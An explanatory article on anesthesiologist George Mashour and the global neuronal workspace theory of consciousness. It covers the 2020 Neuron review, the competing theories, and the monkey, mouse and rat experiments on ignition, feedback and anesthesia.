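# George Mashour and the global neuronal workspace theory of consciousness

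## George Mashour, the Michigan center and the 2020 review

George A. Mashour is an American anesthesiologist and neuroscientist at the University of Michigan Medical School who studies how the brain loses and regains consciousness under general anesthesia. He was first author of *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, a long review published in *Neuron* in March 2020. The global neuronal workspace (GNW) hypothesis is one of the leading scientific accounts of consciousness. It holds that specialized brain regions can process information without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long-range connections amplifies it and makes it available across the brain. The review, by Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, describes the network's anatomy, the experiments that support the hypothesis, and what happens to the network in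 anesthesia, brain injury and sleep.

### Anesthesia and the Michigan center

Mashour studied philosophy as an undergraduate, earned an MD and a PhD in neuroscience at Georgetown University, and trained in anesthesiology at Massachusetts General Hospital. He made his name before 2020 by studying how anesthetics with very different chemical structures and molecular targets can all abolish consciousness. Researchers already knew that two common anesthetics, propofol and sevoflurane, break down communication between the frontal and parietal cortex, but they did not know whether ketamine, which acts on different molecules, does the same. Mashour's team tested this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. According to The Scientist's *A Common Path to Unconsciousness*, the results were the strongest evidence yet that all anesthetics might work this way.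 Jamie Sleigh of the University of Auckland, who was not involved in the study, wrote that the paper would become a landmark if later work confirmed it.

The National Academy of Medicine elected Mashour in 2018, crediting him with research that led to a common neural correlate of anesthetic unconsciousness (Association of University Anesthesiologists, *George Mashour, M.D., Ph.D., Elected to National Academy of Medicine*, 2018). Such a correlate is a pattern of brain activity that accompanies unconsciousness whichever class of anesthetic is used.

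Mashour founded the Center for Consciousness Science at Michigan's medical school in 2014 and was its first director. Few centers anywhere focused on consciousness, which the center gives as one reason it was created. It covers research, teaching and clinical care. Mashour became chair of Michigan's anesthesiology department in December 2019, according to Michigan Medicine's *George Mashour, M.D., Ph.D. appointed senior associate dean for faculty*. He gave up the directorship when he took that post, according to *Dr. George Mashour succeeds 30-year anesthesia department chair at Michigan Medicine* in Becker's ASC. He therefore no longer ran the center when the *Neuron* review came out three months later, though he still listed it as an affiliation. He is now the medical school's vice dean for faculty and remains on the center's core faculty.

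The center's current director is Zirui Huang. Huang trained in biotechnology and cognitive neuroscience in Beijing, then held fellowships in Ottawa and, from 2016, at Michigan, according to the University of Michigan staff profile *Zirui Huang, PhD*. Huang works mainly with brain imaging and studies how large-scale networks, and the circuits between the cortex and the thalamus (a structure deep in the brain), support different states and contents of consciousness. Anthony Hudetz is scientific director, according to the Center for Consciousness Science's *Consciousness Science Faculty* page.

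### What the review means by "consciousness"

Much of the argument over the workspace depends on how terms are defined, and Mashour and his co-authors define theirs at the start. The level of consciousness is a person's overall state, such as awake, drowsy, asleep, comatose or anesthetized. The content is whatever the person experiences at a given moment, such as a red rose rather than a yellow sun. They treat the two as distinct but not fully separable, and they want the GNW to account for both. Experiments with anesthetics mainly test a theory's account of level, while experiments with images so faint that people see them on only half the trials test its account of content.

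A patient who is unresponsive under anesthesia may be dreaming, and therefore still conscious. For such cases, in *Consciousness*, an essay in *Anesthesia & Analgesia*, Mashour (2022) distinguishes connected consciousness, the experience of things in the environment, from disconnected consciousness, experience that the brain produces without them.

The other, more contentious distinction is between phenomenal consciousness and conscious access. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience itself, whatever use the brain makes of it. Conscious access is the availability of information for reasoning, memory, report and action. In the review, "consciousness" means conscious access unless otherwise specified. A person can have access to information without reporting it or acting on it, which is why Mashour and his coauthors are interested in no-report experiments, where subjects do not respond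 to each stimulus.

This convention reflects a substantive assumption. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggested in 2001 that the global availability of information is itself what people subjectively experience as a conscious state. If they are right, a theory of access also explains experience, but if experience can occur without access, the evidence in the review bears only on access. Mashour and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of the distinction between access and experience "remains hotly debated", and they lean toward doubting that it is important.

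Mashour's wording in his 2022 essay is slightly different. He defines access as the broad availability of an *experience* to other cognitive processes, which suggests that the experience comes first and is then shared. He also lists the "hard problem", the worry that a complete account of neural function might still leave subjectivity unexplained. One line in a glossary is weak evidence, but the essay does not contain the 2001 identification of experience with availability.

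### From Baars to the 2020 review

The workspace began as a psychological theory in Bernard Baars's *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). Baars proposed that localized processors in the brain handle perceptual contents, and that a content becomes conscious only when the brain broadcasts it widely to the other processors. His workspace connected processors for the past (memory), the present (the senses and attention) and the future (values, plans for movement, speech).

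Baars also suggested that this happens in the reticular-thalamic activating system, a diffuse network that runs up from the brainstem and keeps the brain aroused. Mashour and colleagues object that this proposal confuses the level of consciousness with its content. The reticular formation controls how awake someone is, but that does not explain why an awake person sees the rose and not the sun.

Ten years later Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux described the idea in more definite anatomical terms. Their 1998 model has two computational spaces. One consists of specialized areas for perception, movement, memory and evaluation. The other consists of excitatory neurons, spread widely through the cortex, whose long axons run to the specialized areas and receive connections back from them. These workspace neurons select a piece of information and broadcast it by recruiting or suppressing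 specialized areas. They placed the workspace largely in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, toward the front of the brain, and in the inferior parietal cortex, farther back.

They first applied the model to the Stroop task, in which a person must name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. In the simulation, workspace activity rose while the network was learning the task, when it performed the task with effort, and after errors. Brain-imaging researchers could then look for this pattern. Later versions, from 2003, added ignition, the sudden and self-sustaining activation of the network once a signal passes a threshold.

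The 2020 review brought together four researchers from different fields. Mashour's field was anesthesia. Pieter Roelfsema, of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience in Amsterdam, works on vision, attention and how the brain binds an object's features together. In 2000 he and Victor Lamme published an influential paper on feedback processing, in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. Lamme later made such feedback the basis of a rival theory. Changeux, of the Institut Pasteur and the Collège de France in Paris, approached consciousness from molecular biology, including work with genetically modified mice. Dehaene, of the Collège de France and the NeuroSpin brain-imaging center, has spent two decades comparing brain responses to stimuli that people notice with responses to ones they miss. He also speaks for the theory in public, and presented the GNW when the Association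 for the Scientific Study of Consciousness staged a debate among four theories in 2022 (Mudrik, 2025).

Mashour is the first of the review's four authors, but the corresponding authors are Changeux and Dehaene, who had proposed the hypothesis. The paper has no statement of who wrote which part, and nothing in print supports crediting the pages on anesthesia to Mashour, an anesthesiologist, or those on visual cortex to Roelfsema.

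### Four theories side by side

Mashour and colleagues compare the GNW with three other theories. They are proponents of the GNW, but their summaries of the other theories cite recent statements by those theories' proponents.

| Theory | What makes a process conscious | What the prefrontal cortex does |
|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace (GNW) | Information from one or more specialized processors enters a large, reverberating network, and the other processors gain access to it | Serves as an important hub; helps to integrate brain functions and contributes to ignition |
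| Integrated information theory (IIT) | Information is both integrated and differentiated, and does not break down into causally independent parts | Inessential to experience; contributes to later cognition such as planning and verbal report |
| Higher-order theory | A representation of X enters a second representation, such as "I currently see X" | Essential, in some of its regions, because it generates the second representation |
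| Recurrent processing theory | Loops from higher to lower areas and back shape the neural code | Inessential to experience; contributes to later cognition such as planning and verbal report |

Recurrent processing theory is the closest theory to the GNW in mechanism. In both theories, consciousness requires feedback, and a signal that only travels forward through the brain stays unconscious. But Lamme considers loops within the sensory pathways sufficient for phenomenal experience, while the GNW requires a wider circuit that includes frontal and parietal areas.

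The GNW resembles higher-order theory anatomically, since both give the prefrontal cortex a central place. Higher-order theory treats this area as the ultimate source of consciousness, because it holds that a perception is conscious only when the brain represents itself as having that perception. In the GNW, the prefrontal cortex is one hub among several, alongside parietal, temporal and cingulate areas. Mashour and colleagues also object that higher-order theory gives consciousness no clear function, whereas in the GNW its function is to share information.

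Integrated information theory (IIT) is a mathematical theory that identifies consciousness with integrated cause-and-effect power within a system. A quantity called phi measures how much of this power a system has, whether the system is biological or artificial. IIT's proponents locate experience in a posterior hot zone, the sensory and association areas at the back of the cortex. Phi is very hard to compute from large-scale brain recordings, so researchers use substitutes.

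The disagreement over the prefrontal cortex may be partly about what needs explaining, since IIT and recurrent processing theory address phenomenal experience and the GNW addresses access. Even so, the prefrontal column seems the obvious place to set up a decisive experiment, and much later research has treated it as one. Anesthesia did not settle the disagreement. Mashour and colleagues concede that anesthetics suppress feedback both locally and across the brain, which fits all four theories.

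### How far Mashour commits himself

Mashour and his three co-authors concluded in 2020 that the hypothesis "remains robust" more than two decades after its formulation, and that extensive support for its main tenets was beginning to arrive. Mashour has been more reserved when speaking for himself.

His earlier solo work does point toward the workspace theory. The 2020 review cites a 2013 paper of his for the possibility that chemically diverse anesthetics work through one proximate cause, the disruption of the reverberating networks that the GNW relies on. In *Top-down mechanisms of anesthetic-induced unconsciousness*, published a year later, Mashour concluded that emerging evidence tied both consciousness "in the experiential sense of the word" and its loss under anesthesia to higher-order processes in the brain. But a higher-order theorist could accept that conclusion as readily as a proponent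 of the GNW.

The 2022 essay covers five prominent theories, starting with the GNW, and Mashour endorses none of them. He reuses the comparison from the *Neuron* review and adds a column on anesthetic effects, which lists findings consistent with each of the GNW, IIT and recurrent processing theory. In a note under the table, he writes that existing data on anesthetic unconsciousness cannot unambiguously decide among the theories. The fifth theory is orchestrated objective reduction, which proposes that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, part of the internal skeleton of cells. Mashour calls it speculative and controversial but thinks it is worth learning how anesthetics act at the subatomic level. He co-authored one of the experiments he cites on that point.

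The essay's neutrality is only weak evidence of doubt about the GNW. It was written for a journal's centenary to persuade anesthesiologists to take up consciousness as a scientific problem. An author with that aim has little reason to favor one theory. The essay also calls the prefrontal cortex "the site of ignition" in the GNW. This is blunter than the 2020 review, which insists that conscious access does not happen in any single node.

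Mashour published in *Neuron* again as the sole author of *Anesthesia and the neurobiology of consciousness* (2024). According to the abstract, the paper covers sleep, early sensory processing, large-scale brain networks and arousal from anesthesia, and discusses what the anesthetized state implies for the science of consciousness. The abstract does not mention any theory by name, so it can't be read as support for the GNW or opposition to it.

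Mashour has most consistently studied how anesthetics affect communication across the cortex and what role the prefrontal cortex plays in arousal. His 2022 paper with Dinesh Pal and Emery Brown addresses the second topic, which concerns the level of consciousness. Someone could accept everything it says about the prefrontal cortex and arousal and still reject the GNW's account of conscious content. Mashour is better described as a co-author and sympathetic investigator than as an adherent.

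### One research line among nine

GNW is only part of the work at the Center for Consciousness Science, which Mashour founded. The center's *Consciousness Science Research* page lists nine lines of research, one of which covers both workspace theory and the role of the prefrontal cortex. The others include the neural control of sleep and pain, the effect of anesthetics on information integration in the cortex, computer models of how consciousness emerges in large networks, memory, and the physiology of near-death experience in cardiac arrest survivors.

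The center's members also work within competing frameworks. In 2018 Hudetz, Mashour, UnCheol Lee and others published a method of estimating IIT's phi from human EEG recordings. Lee's group studies criticality, the condition of a network poised between order and disorder, as an explanation of how the brain switches between modes of processing. In 2023 Huang published an update of the temporospatial theory of consciousness, which explains consciousness by the nesting of brain activity across scales of time and space. Hudetz also co-wrote a 2024 chapter that offers an Aristotelian-Thomistic framework for detecting hidden consciousness in unresponsive people.

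When the center's researchers take a side, they tend to take a broad one. In October 2024, Rui Dai, Hyunwoo Jang, Hudetz, Huang and Mashour posted a preprint whose title announced support for "Global Theories of Consciousness", in the plural. In August 2026, the same five published a paper in *Cell Reports* on brain organization in psychedelic and sedated states, and its title mentions no theory. Huang interpreted the result to mean that the integration, efficiency and complexity of brain activity may be fundamental to consciousness (Malcom, *Psychedelics and anesthetics create mirror image patterns in the brain*). Proponents of either the GNW or IIT could agree with that.

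## How the workspace is said to make information conscious

When the same faint spot of light flashes on a screen many times, a person sees it on some trials and misses it on others. Mashour and colleagues argue that the first 200 milliseconds of brain activity can be much the same in both cases. In their account, the person sees the spot only if the signal then sets off a much larger reaction that spreads across the brain and outlasts the flash.

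### From a flash to a broadcast

The signal first travels forward through the visual system, from the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain to areas that handle more complex features. This feedforward wave depends mainly on AMPA receptors, fast-acting receptors for the neurotransmitter glutamate. Its size and duration vary with the strength of the flash. At this stage, the person is not aware of the flash.

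Higher areas then send signals back to the lower areas that activated them. This feedback relies more on NMDA receptors, which also respond to glutamate but act more slowly. It strengthens the incoming activity, which in turn produces more feedback. Drug experiments by Self and colleagues in 2012 supported this division between the two receptors. Mashour and colleagues also point to a form of encephalitis in which antibodies attack NMDA receptors, and patients develop psychotic symptoms and then lose consciousness completely. This evidence is weaker because NMDA receptors have many other functions in the brain.

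If activity in the higher areas stays below a threshold, the loops can't sustain themselves and the activity fades, sometimes over more than a second. If activity crosses the threshold, the network ignites, meaning the workspace neurons that represent the spot suddenly fire together and keep firing after the spot has gone.

These neurons also keep competing content out of the workspace by inhibiting the workspace neurons that represent it. The P3b, a slow electrical wave that often follows a stimulus people notice, may reflect this inhibition, according to an interpretation described in *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* (2026).

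The ignited network broadcasts the information to the specialized areas, so the person can remember the spot, describe it or look toward it.

Experiments on people fit several of these steps. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, studied masking, in which a second image follows a flashed target and can hide it. People miss the target unless the mask comes more than about 50 milliseconds later. In models of conscious access, this delay is the time feedback loops need to become self-sustaining. Sanchez and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of broadcast across sight, hearing and touch. They trained a computer program to distinguish perceived from unperceived stimuli and found a late pattern, after 200 milliseconds, that all three senses shared. Activity in visual areas even carried information about whether someone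 had detected a sound.

A cue that arrives as late as 900 milliseconds after a weak flash can make people see the flash when they would otherwise have missed it. Mashour and colleagues take this as evidence that conscious access is a separate, late stage, since early visual processing of the flash is over by then.

### The neurons and areas of the workspace

In the GNW, large pyramidal cells, named for the shape of their cell bodies, do the broadcasting. Those in layers II and III, nearer the surface of the cortex, play the main role, and those in the deeper layer V contribute. These cells link the prefrontal and parietal areas of the 1998 model, as well as the anterior temporal cortex, the anterior and posterior cingulate cortex, and the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. Nerve-tracing studies in monkeys found that such areas form a densely connected core through which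 other parts of the cortex can exchange information.

Mashour and colleagues give the prefrontal cortex a key role because it has a higher density of the neurons needed for broadcasting, but they do not place conscious access there alone. They compare the workspace to a distributed "router" whose hubs communicate so quickly that information in one soon reaches the rest. Because the network is so widespread, they do not expect a single lesion to abolish consciousness, except in the most severe cases of damage to both sides of the brain. The workspace is not purely cortical, since loops through the thalamus and cerebellum also help to keep neurons firing.

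Even V1 can join the workspace for some tasks. Supèr and colleagues (2001) showed monkeys a square made of short lines that differed from the background only in orientation. The first response in V1 was the same whether or not the monkey detected the square. Later, V1 neurons responded more to the square than to the background, but only when the monkey detected it. Feedback from higher areas probably caused this later difference. Mashour and colleagues conclude that V1 may take part when a task depends on fine visual detail, while sustained activity in the prefrontal cortex and connected areas may accompany conscious perception in general.

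This flexibility makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because inactivity in any one sensory area does not count against it. The claim about the prefrontal cortex and its associated regions is easier to test.

### Simulated ignition

The earliest evidence that such a network could ignite came from computer models. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) simulated columns of neurons, each joining a patch of cortex to the thalamus. A single column responded only for as long as a stimulus lasted. They then connected columns into a hierarchy of four areas, with two competing representations in each. Very brief stimuli still produced only a brief wave. But any stimulus longer than a critical duration made activity reverberate through all four areas for 200 to 300 milliseconds, even if the stimulus itself was brief. With the top-down connections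 disabled, the network never ignited.

Near the threshold, ignition was all or nothing. Dehaene and Changeux presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times. The first, feedforward burst appeared on most trials, but the second burst, which depends on feedback, tended to be either absent or intense, depending on the state of the network when the stimulus arrived.

The threshold also depended on arousal, which the model represented as a current from the brain's arousal systems. With a strong current, a 5-millisecond stimulus could ignite the network. With a weaker one, the stimulus had to last more than 30 milliseconds, and with a very weak one even long and intense stimuli failed to ignite it. The model thus connects the level of consciousness to its content, because no stimulus can ignite the network without enough arousal.

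The models explain failures of attention through inhibition between contents. The 2003 simulation reproduced the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two stimuli that come in quick succession. The 2005 network sometimes ignited without any stimulus, with activity starting in the highest area and spreading downward. A stimulus that arrived during one of these episodes produced only a short feedforward wave. Dehaene and Changeux compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in mental activity fail to notice something obvious. Conversely, a stimulus that arrived just before a spontaneous ignition would have begun prevented it.

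Dehaene and Changeux caution that the duration of 200 to 300 milliseconds depends on the parameters they chose. They also built in the long feedback loops their hypothesis requires, so it is not very surprising that the network ignited.

Joglekar and colleagues (2018) offer a more independent test. They based their macaque model on a theory largely separate from the GNW and used connections measured in tracing studies. Ignition still emerged, late and suddenly, as long as local inhibition balanced the excitation. The signal had to be strong enough to reach the prefrontal cortex, which then set off reverberation in a network that included the posterior parietal cortex. This makes the prefrontal cortex more important for starting ignition than the word "hub" suggests.

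Simulations like these show that a brain wired in this way could ignite. They can't show that ignition is what makes information conscious.

### What happened in the monkeys' brains

Van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold for conscious report*, looked for ignition in awake monkeys. Roelfsema, who led the study, and Dehaene, who built its model, also wrote the *Neuron* review with two others.

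On half the trials, a faint circle appeared for 50 milliseconds. The monkey waited another 450 milliseconds, a delay meant to prevent reflexive eye movements, and then looked at where the circle had been. If it had not detected a circle, it looked at a small gray "reject dot" instead. The researchers set the contrast so that the monkeys detected about 80% of the circles. When there was no circle, the monkeys reported one about 5% to 10% of the time.

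Electrodes recorded the firing of neurons in V1, in V4 (a middle stage of the visual system) and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The task has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Circle shown? | Monkey's report | Prefrontal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Circle | Strong and sustained |
| Miss | Yes | No circle | Weaker and quick to decay |
| False alarm | No | Circle | Gradual rise, on average, before the eye movement |
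| Correct rejection | No | No circle | Lower than on false alarms |

Van Vugt and colleagues measured activity on misses as a percentage of the activity on hits at the same contrast. For the hardest circles, which the monkeys detected less than 40% of the time, 46% of the activity remained in V1 but only 14% in V4. Much of the signal had therefore been lost before V1, and more was lost between V1 and V4. The signal from easy circles, which the monkeys detected more than 80% of the time, got farther. On the rare misses, 83% of the activity remained in V4 and 22% in the prefrontal cortex. For circles of intermediate difficulty, activity also fell between V4 and the prefrontal cortex, from 62% to 33%.

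A stimulus can thus fail to reach consciousness at several stages of processing. The results also complicate the idea that early processing is the same for seen and unseen stimuli, since even V1 responded less on misses. But early activity alone did not determine whether the monkeys detected a circle. V1 and V4 fired at least as strongly when the monkeys missed an easy circle as when they detected a hard one. Activity in the prefrontal cortex differed much more sharply between hits and misses, at every level of contrast.

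Visual signals can bypass V1, so van Vugt and colleagues also tested the route from V1 to V4 directly. They stimulated V1 with five electrical pulses, which could make the monkeys see a phosphene, an illusory spot of light. Even at the same current, V4 responded more when the monkeys reported the phosphene than when they missed it. On misses, 16% of the V4 activity remained with weak currents and 83% with strong ones. So weak signals were often lost before or in V4, while strong signals could pass through V4 and still go unreported.

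When no circle was on the screen, activity in V4 and the prefrontal cortex was higher before a false alarm than before a correct rejection. Some of the extra activity was already present in the 300 milliseconds before a circle could have appeared. In van Vugt and colleagues' model, random fluctuations sometimes push the frontal and parietal areas over the threshold for ignition. These spontaneous ignitions happen at different times on different trials, so activity averaged across trials rises gradually, as it did in the monkeys.

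Mashour and colleagues treat false alarms as trials with a conscious percept. That is a reasonable reading, but a monkey that guesses wrongly or moves its eyes by mistake behaves the same way as one that really sees a spot.

The prefrontal neurons also help to plan eye movements, which the monkeys used to report a circle. Van Vugt and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate experience from access and report. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* (2024) partly addresses this problem. Electrodes inside people's brains picked up prefrontal activity related to visual awareness 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, even when the task minimized the influence of preparing a movement.

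Also in 2018, *Science* published a commentary by Mashour in the same issue as the monkey study. getAbstract's short summary of it, *The Controversial Correlates of Consciousness*, gives the main point as new evidence that the prefrontal cortex ignites the networks that support consciousness. getAbstract lists van Vugt and colleagues and Joglekar and colleagues as the commentary's references, so Mashour discussed the recordings alongside the macaque model. The summary also places missed signals in the realm of phenomenal consciousness, but it is weak evidence that Mashour holds this view, because it wrongly states that the monkeys made no eye movement when they missed a circle. The 2020 review calls missed stimuli subliminal.

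### Ignition as a detection threshold

Psychologists already used signal detection theory to explain why people sometimes miss faint stimuli. According to the theory, each trial produces an internal signal of variable strength, and a person reports a stimulus when the signal exceeds a threshold. Even with no stimulus, random noise sometimes exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm. The theory does not specify what the signal or the threshold corresponds to in the brain.

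Suppose, for example, that the internal signal averages 0 without a flash and 1.5 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 either way. The observer's sensitivity, or d′, is the difference between the averages in standard deviations, here 1.5. With a threshold of 2, the observer detects about 31% of flashes and has false alarms on about 2% of the trials without one. With a threshold of 1, detection rises to about 69% and false alarms to about 16%. Lowering the threshold makes the observer more willing to say yes but no better at distinguishing a flash from noise, since d′ is still 1.5.

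Van Vugt and colleagues propose that the threshold in this theory is the amount of activity needed for ignition. Before each trial they measured several signs of the monkey's brain state, including pupil size, brain rhythms and how quickly the monkey started the trial. One combination of these signs predicted false alarms and was associated with higher firing in all three areas before the stimulus. In the example, higher background activity adds the same amount to the signal whether or not there is a flash. If it adds 1 and the ignition threshold stays at 2, the result is again 69% hits and 16% false alarms.

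A different combination predicted hits without much change in false alarms, and it was associated with better transmission to higher areas. In the example, better transmission would raise the average only for trials with a flash. If that average rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the observer detects 69% of flashes with 2% false alarms.

The combined signs distinguished future hits from misses only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Still, they give the quantities in signal detection theory a plausible basis in the brain. That basis doesn't depend on the GNW being right about consciousness, since any system that detects faint signals needs some kind of threshold.

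### Silencing feedback in mice

The monkey recordings mostly show that sustained prefrontal activity accompanies a report, not that it is necessary for one. Experiments on touch in mice go further. Sachidhanandam and colleagues (2013) and Takahashi and colleagues (2016) found that late activity in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, predicted whether a mouse would detect a stimulus. Feedback from the frontal cortex amplified this activity, which involved NMDA receptors on the outer branches of the sensory neurons.

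Manita and colleagues (2015) then used optogenetics, a method of controlling neurons with light, to silence feedback from the secondary motor cortex, a higher area, to the somatosensory cortex. The late activity weakened and the mice no longer perceived the touch. Mashour and colleagues cite this as evidence that feedback helps cause perception rather than merely accompanying it.

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a feedforward signal is enough for perception. It is weaker evidence for a global workspace, because interrupting one pathway does not show that perception needs a broadcast across the whole brain. The researchers also had to infer perception from the mice's behavior.

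*The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* (2024) analyzed recordings from two visual detection experiments in mice and built a small model of V1, the posterior parietal cortex and the prefrontal cortex. The model needed the prefrontal cortex to produce the late wave in V1 that accompanies a report, but the prefrontal cortex could do this only through the parietal cortex, which had "the final veto". This fits the claim that the prefrontal cortex is one hub among several better than the view that it ignites the network by itself.

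### Attention and working memory

Ignition also keeps information active after the stimulus has gone, much like working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. In van Vugt and colleagues' experiment, the monkeys had to remember the circle for almost half a second before they could respond. Mashour and colleagues interpret ignition there as the step by which a faint stimulus enters working memory as the item under attention.

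Mashour and colleagues distinguish attention from consciousness. A cue that people never consciously see can still draw their attention to a location and improve their perception of whatever appears there. Mashour and colleagues suggest that attention is a set of filters, many of which work unconsciously, and that only the last one controls entry to the workspace.

People can keep several items in working memory, but Mashour and colleagues propose that only the item under attention is conscious. Neurons across much of the brain represent that item by continuing to fire. The other items are held through weaker, more local firing or through temporary changes in the strength of synapses, called activity-silent memory. They remain unconscious until attention returns to them and widespread firing resumes. Someone remembering a shape and a phone number, for example, would be conscious of only one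 of them at a time.

Silent synaptic changes can preserve an item, but the theory predicts that the brain must reactivate it before doing anything new with it, such as mentally rotating a remembered shape. Trübutschek and colleagues (2019) found that when people had to transform remembered information, activity representing it reappeared, along with the usual signatures of conscious access. Mashour and colleagues would therefore reserve the term "working memory" for active storage and call silent storage "short-term memory".

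## What anesthesia adds, and how far the center's experiments support the theory

The experiments described so far mostly compare stimuli that people notice with stimuli that they miss. General anesthesia allows a different comparison because it removes consciousness altogether for minutes or hours. If the GNW is right, any drug that does this should disable the workspace, whatever it does to individual neurons.

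### Three drugs with one effect in common

Propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine are all anesthetics, but they act on different molecules. Propofol mainly strengthens the effect of GABA, an inhibitory neurotransmitter. Sevoflurane does this too, and has many other effects. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors.

Ketamine made it hard to find a common mechanism of anesthesia. In his 2014 paper, Mashour noted that, contrary to older explanations, ketamine does not work mainly through GABA, activate the cells in the hypothalamus that promote sleep, lower the metabolism of the thalamus or suppress fast EEG rhythms. He concluded that nobody had found a common cause by starting from molecules or sleep circuits, and that communication across the cortex was a better place to look.

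His main evidence was his team's EEG study of ketamine, published by Lee and colleagues in 2013. They used symbolic transfer entropy, which estimates information flow by how much one brain region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. In surgical patients, flow from frontal to parietal regions fell under ketamine and the two other drugs studied, while flow in the opposite direction appeared to persist. Other researchers have reported a loss of feedback under anesthesia in monkeys, ferrets, rodents and fruit flies.

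Early sensory responses also largely survive anesthesia. Anesthesiologists see this in neurosurgery, where they monitor the nervous system's responses to sounds and to stimulation of the limbs. The brainstem's responses to sound hardly change even at very high doses, but late responses in the cortex are the first to fade. Hudetz and colleagues (2009) likewise found that when rats were shown flashes of light under the anesthetic desflurane, the late response shrank as the dose rose but the early one did not. This resembles what happens when an awake person misses a faint flash, but only near the dose at which people stop responding, because higher doses also suppress the primary sensory cortex.

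Mashour had set out a framework for such findings in *Cognitive unbinding*, a 2013 paper that the review cites. Binding is how the brain joins separately processed information into a whole, and unbinding is the failure of that process. He distinguished the many molecular root causes of anesthesia from a single proximate cause, the breakdown of information processing across the cortex. In the 2014 paper he went further and suggested that this network-level cause might explain unconsciousness better than the molecular ones do, though he acknowledged that there was no evidence for this yet.

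He also acknowledged that the loss of feedback was only correlated with unconsciousness, so it could be a result of losing consciousness rather than the cause. He told readers that his clinical and scientific work inclined him toward cortical explanations, and he disclosed a pending patent on using directional connectivity to assess consciousness.

### Monkeys under anesthesia

Two brain-imaging studies in macaques also supported the argument. Barttfeld and colleagues (2015) and Uhrig and colleagues (2018) measured functional connectivity, the statistical relation between activity in different areas, which does not by itself show that one area influences another. In awake monkeys at rest, the pattern of connectivity changed constantly and was much more varied than the brain's fixed wiring. Propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine all reduced this variety, especially among workspace areas, and the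 remaining patterns stayed close to the wiring. Demertzi and colleagues (2019) later found a similar loss of variety in people in a vegetative or minimally conscious state.

Mashour and colleagues interpret the awake pattern as the spontaneous stream of consciousness moving from one state to the next. This fits the GNW's simulations, in which the workspace sometimes ignites without any stimulus, but it fits IIT at least as well. In comparing the theories, they write that under IIT, consciousness fails when the brain's repertoire of possible states shrinks, which is very close to what the monkey studies found.

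The same thing happens in reverse with the perturbational complexity index, which was developed by researchers inspired by IIT. To calculate it, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the EEG response is. The index falls in sleep, in anesthesia and in the vegetative state. Mashour and colleagues count it as compatible with the GNW, because activity should travel less far when the workspace isn't working. They therefore concede that the effects of anesthetics are broadly consistent with all four of the theories they compare.

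The surviving early responses are open to a similar dispute, which the recordings don't settle. Warnaby and colleagues (2016) found that propofol disconnected part of the insula, a region folded inside the cortex, from the dorsolateral prefrontal and inferior parietal cortex after people had stopped responding but while their brains still produced sensory responses. Mashour and colleagues suggest that fragments of perception may persist in this state without being experienced, because the brain cannot broadcast them. Someone who thinks that loops within sensory areas are enough for experience could reply that the fragments are experienced but can't be used or remembered.

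### Waking rats through the prefrontal cortex

Correlations can't show whether the prefrontal cortex helps to cause the loss or return of consciousness, so the Michigan group ran experiments that change its activity. Pal and colleagues (2018) kept rats under sevoflurane at a clinically relevant concentration and infused carbachol, a drug that mimics the neurotransmitter acetylcholine, into the cortex. The rats woke up while still breathing the anesthetic when the carbachol went into the medial prefrontal cortex, but not when it went into either of two parietal areas.

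Huels, Groenhout and colleagues (2021), in *Inactivation of Prefrontal Cortex Delays Emergence From Sevoflurane Anesthesia*, tried the opposite. They injected tetrodotoxin, a toxin that blocks nerve impulses, into one of three cortical areas, and on another day injected the same rats with saline as a control. The rats then spent 45 minutes under sevoflurane. The researchers timed when each rat lost its righting reflex, the ability to turn from its back onto its feet, and how long the reflex took to return once the gas stopped. Average times were:

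| Area silenced | Rats | Time to lose reflex: saline / toxin | Time to regain reflex: saline / toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | 13 | 162 s / 121 s | 548 s / 957 s |
| Somatosensory cortex | 10 | 264 s / 202 s | 450 s / 480 s |
| Parietal association cortex | 9 | 192 s / 158 s | 526 s / 496 s |

Silencing any of the areas made the rats go under faster, but only silencing the prefrontal cortex delayed their waking, by almost seven minutes. The delay in waking is better evidence, because testing whether a rat has gone under means repeatedly turning it over, which disturbs it and makes the timing unreliable. Tetrodotoxin also blocks nerve fibers that merely pass through an area, so the experiment can't show which prefrontal neurons matter.

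The two experiments are good evidence that the prefrontal cortex helps to control arousal. Huels and colleagues point out that it has rich connections with the arousal centers of the brainstem, which would explain the result without a workspace. A rat getting to its feet shows that it is awake, but not what it is experiencing or how its brain selects one content over another. The negative results for the parietal cortex don't count against the posterior hot zone either, because a region could produce the contents of experience in a waking brain without being able to wake the brain up.

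Ignition depended on arousal in Dehaene and Changeux's simulations, but that arousal came from outside the workspace. The workspace hypothesis could still be true even if the prefrontal cortex had no role in waking an animal, so finding such a role supports it only modestly.

A follow-up by Pal and colleagues (2020) is harder to reconcile with the common-mechanism argument. Stimulating the rats' cortex with drugs reversed the anesthesia but did not restore the EEG measures of functional connectivity. If consciousness disappears because cortical areas stop communicating, the communication should return when the animal wakes. Mashour and colleagues suggest that the stimulation site or the recording method may explain the result. It is also possible that these measures partly track the anesthetic, which was still in the rats' brains, rather than consciousness.

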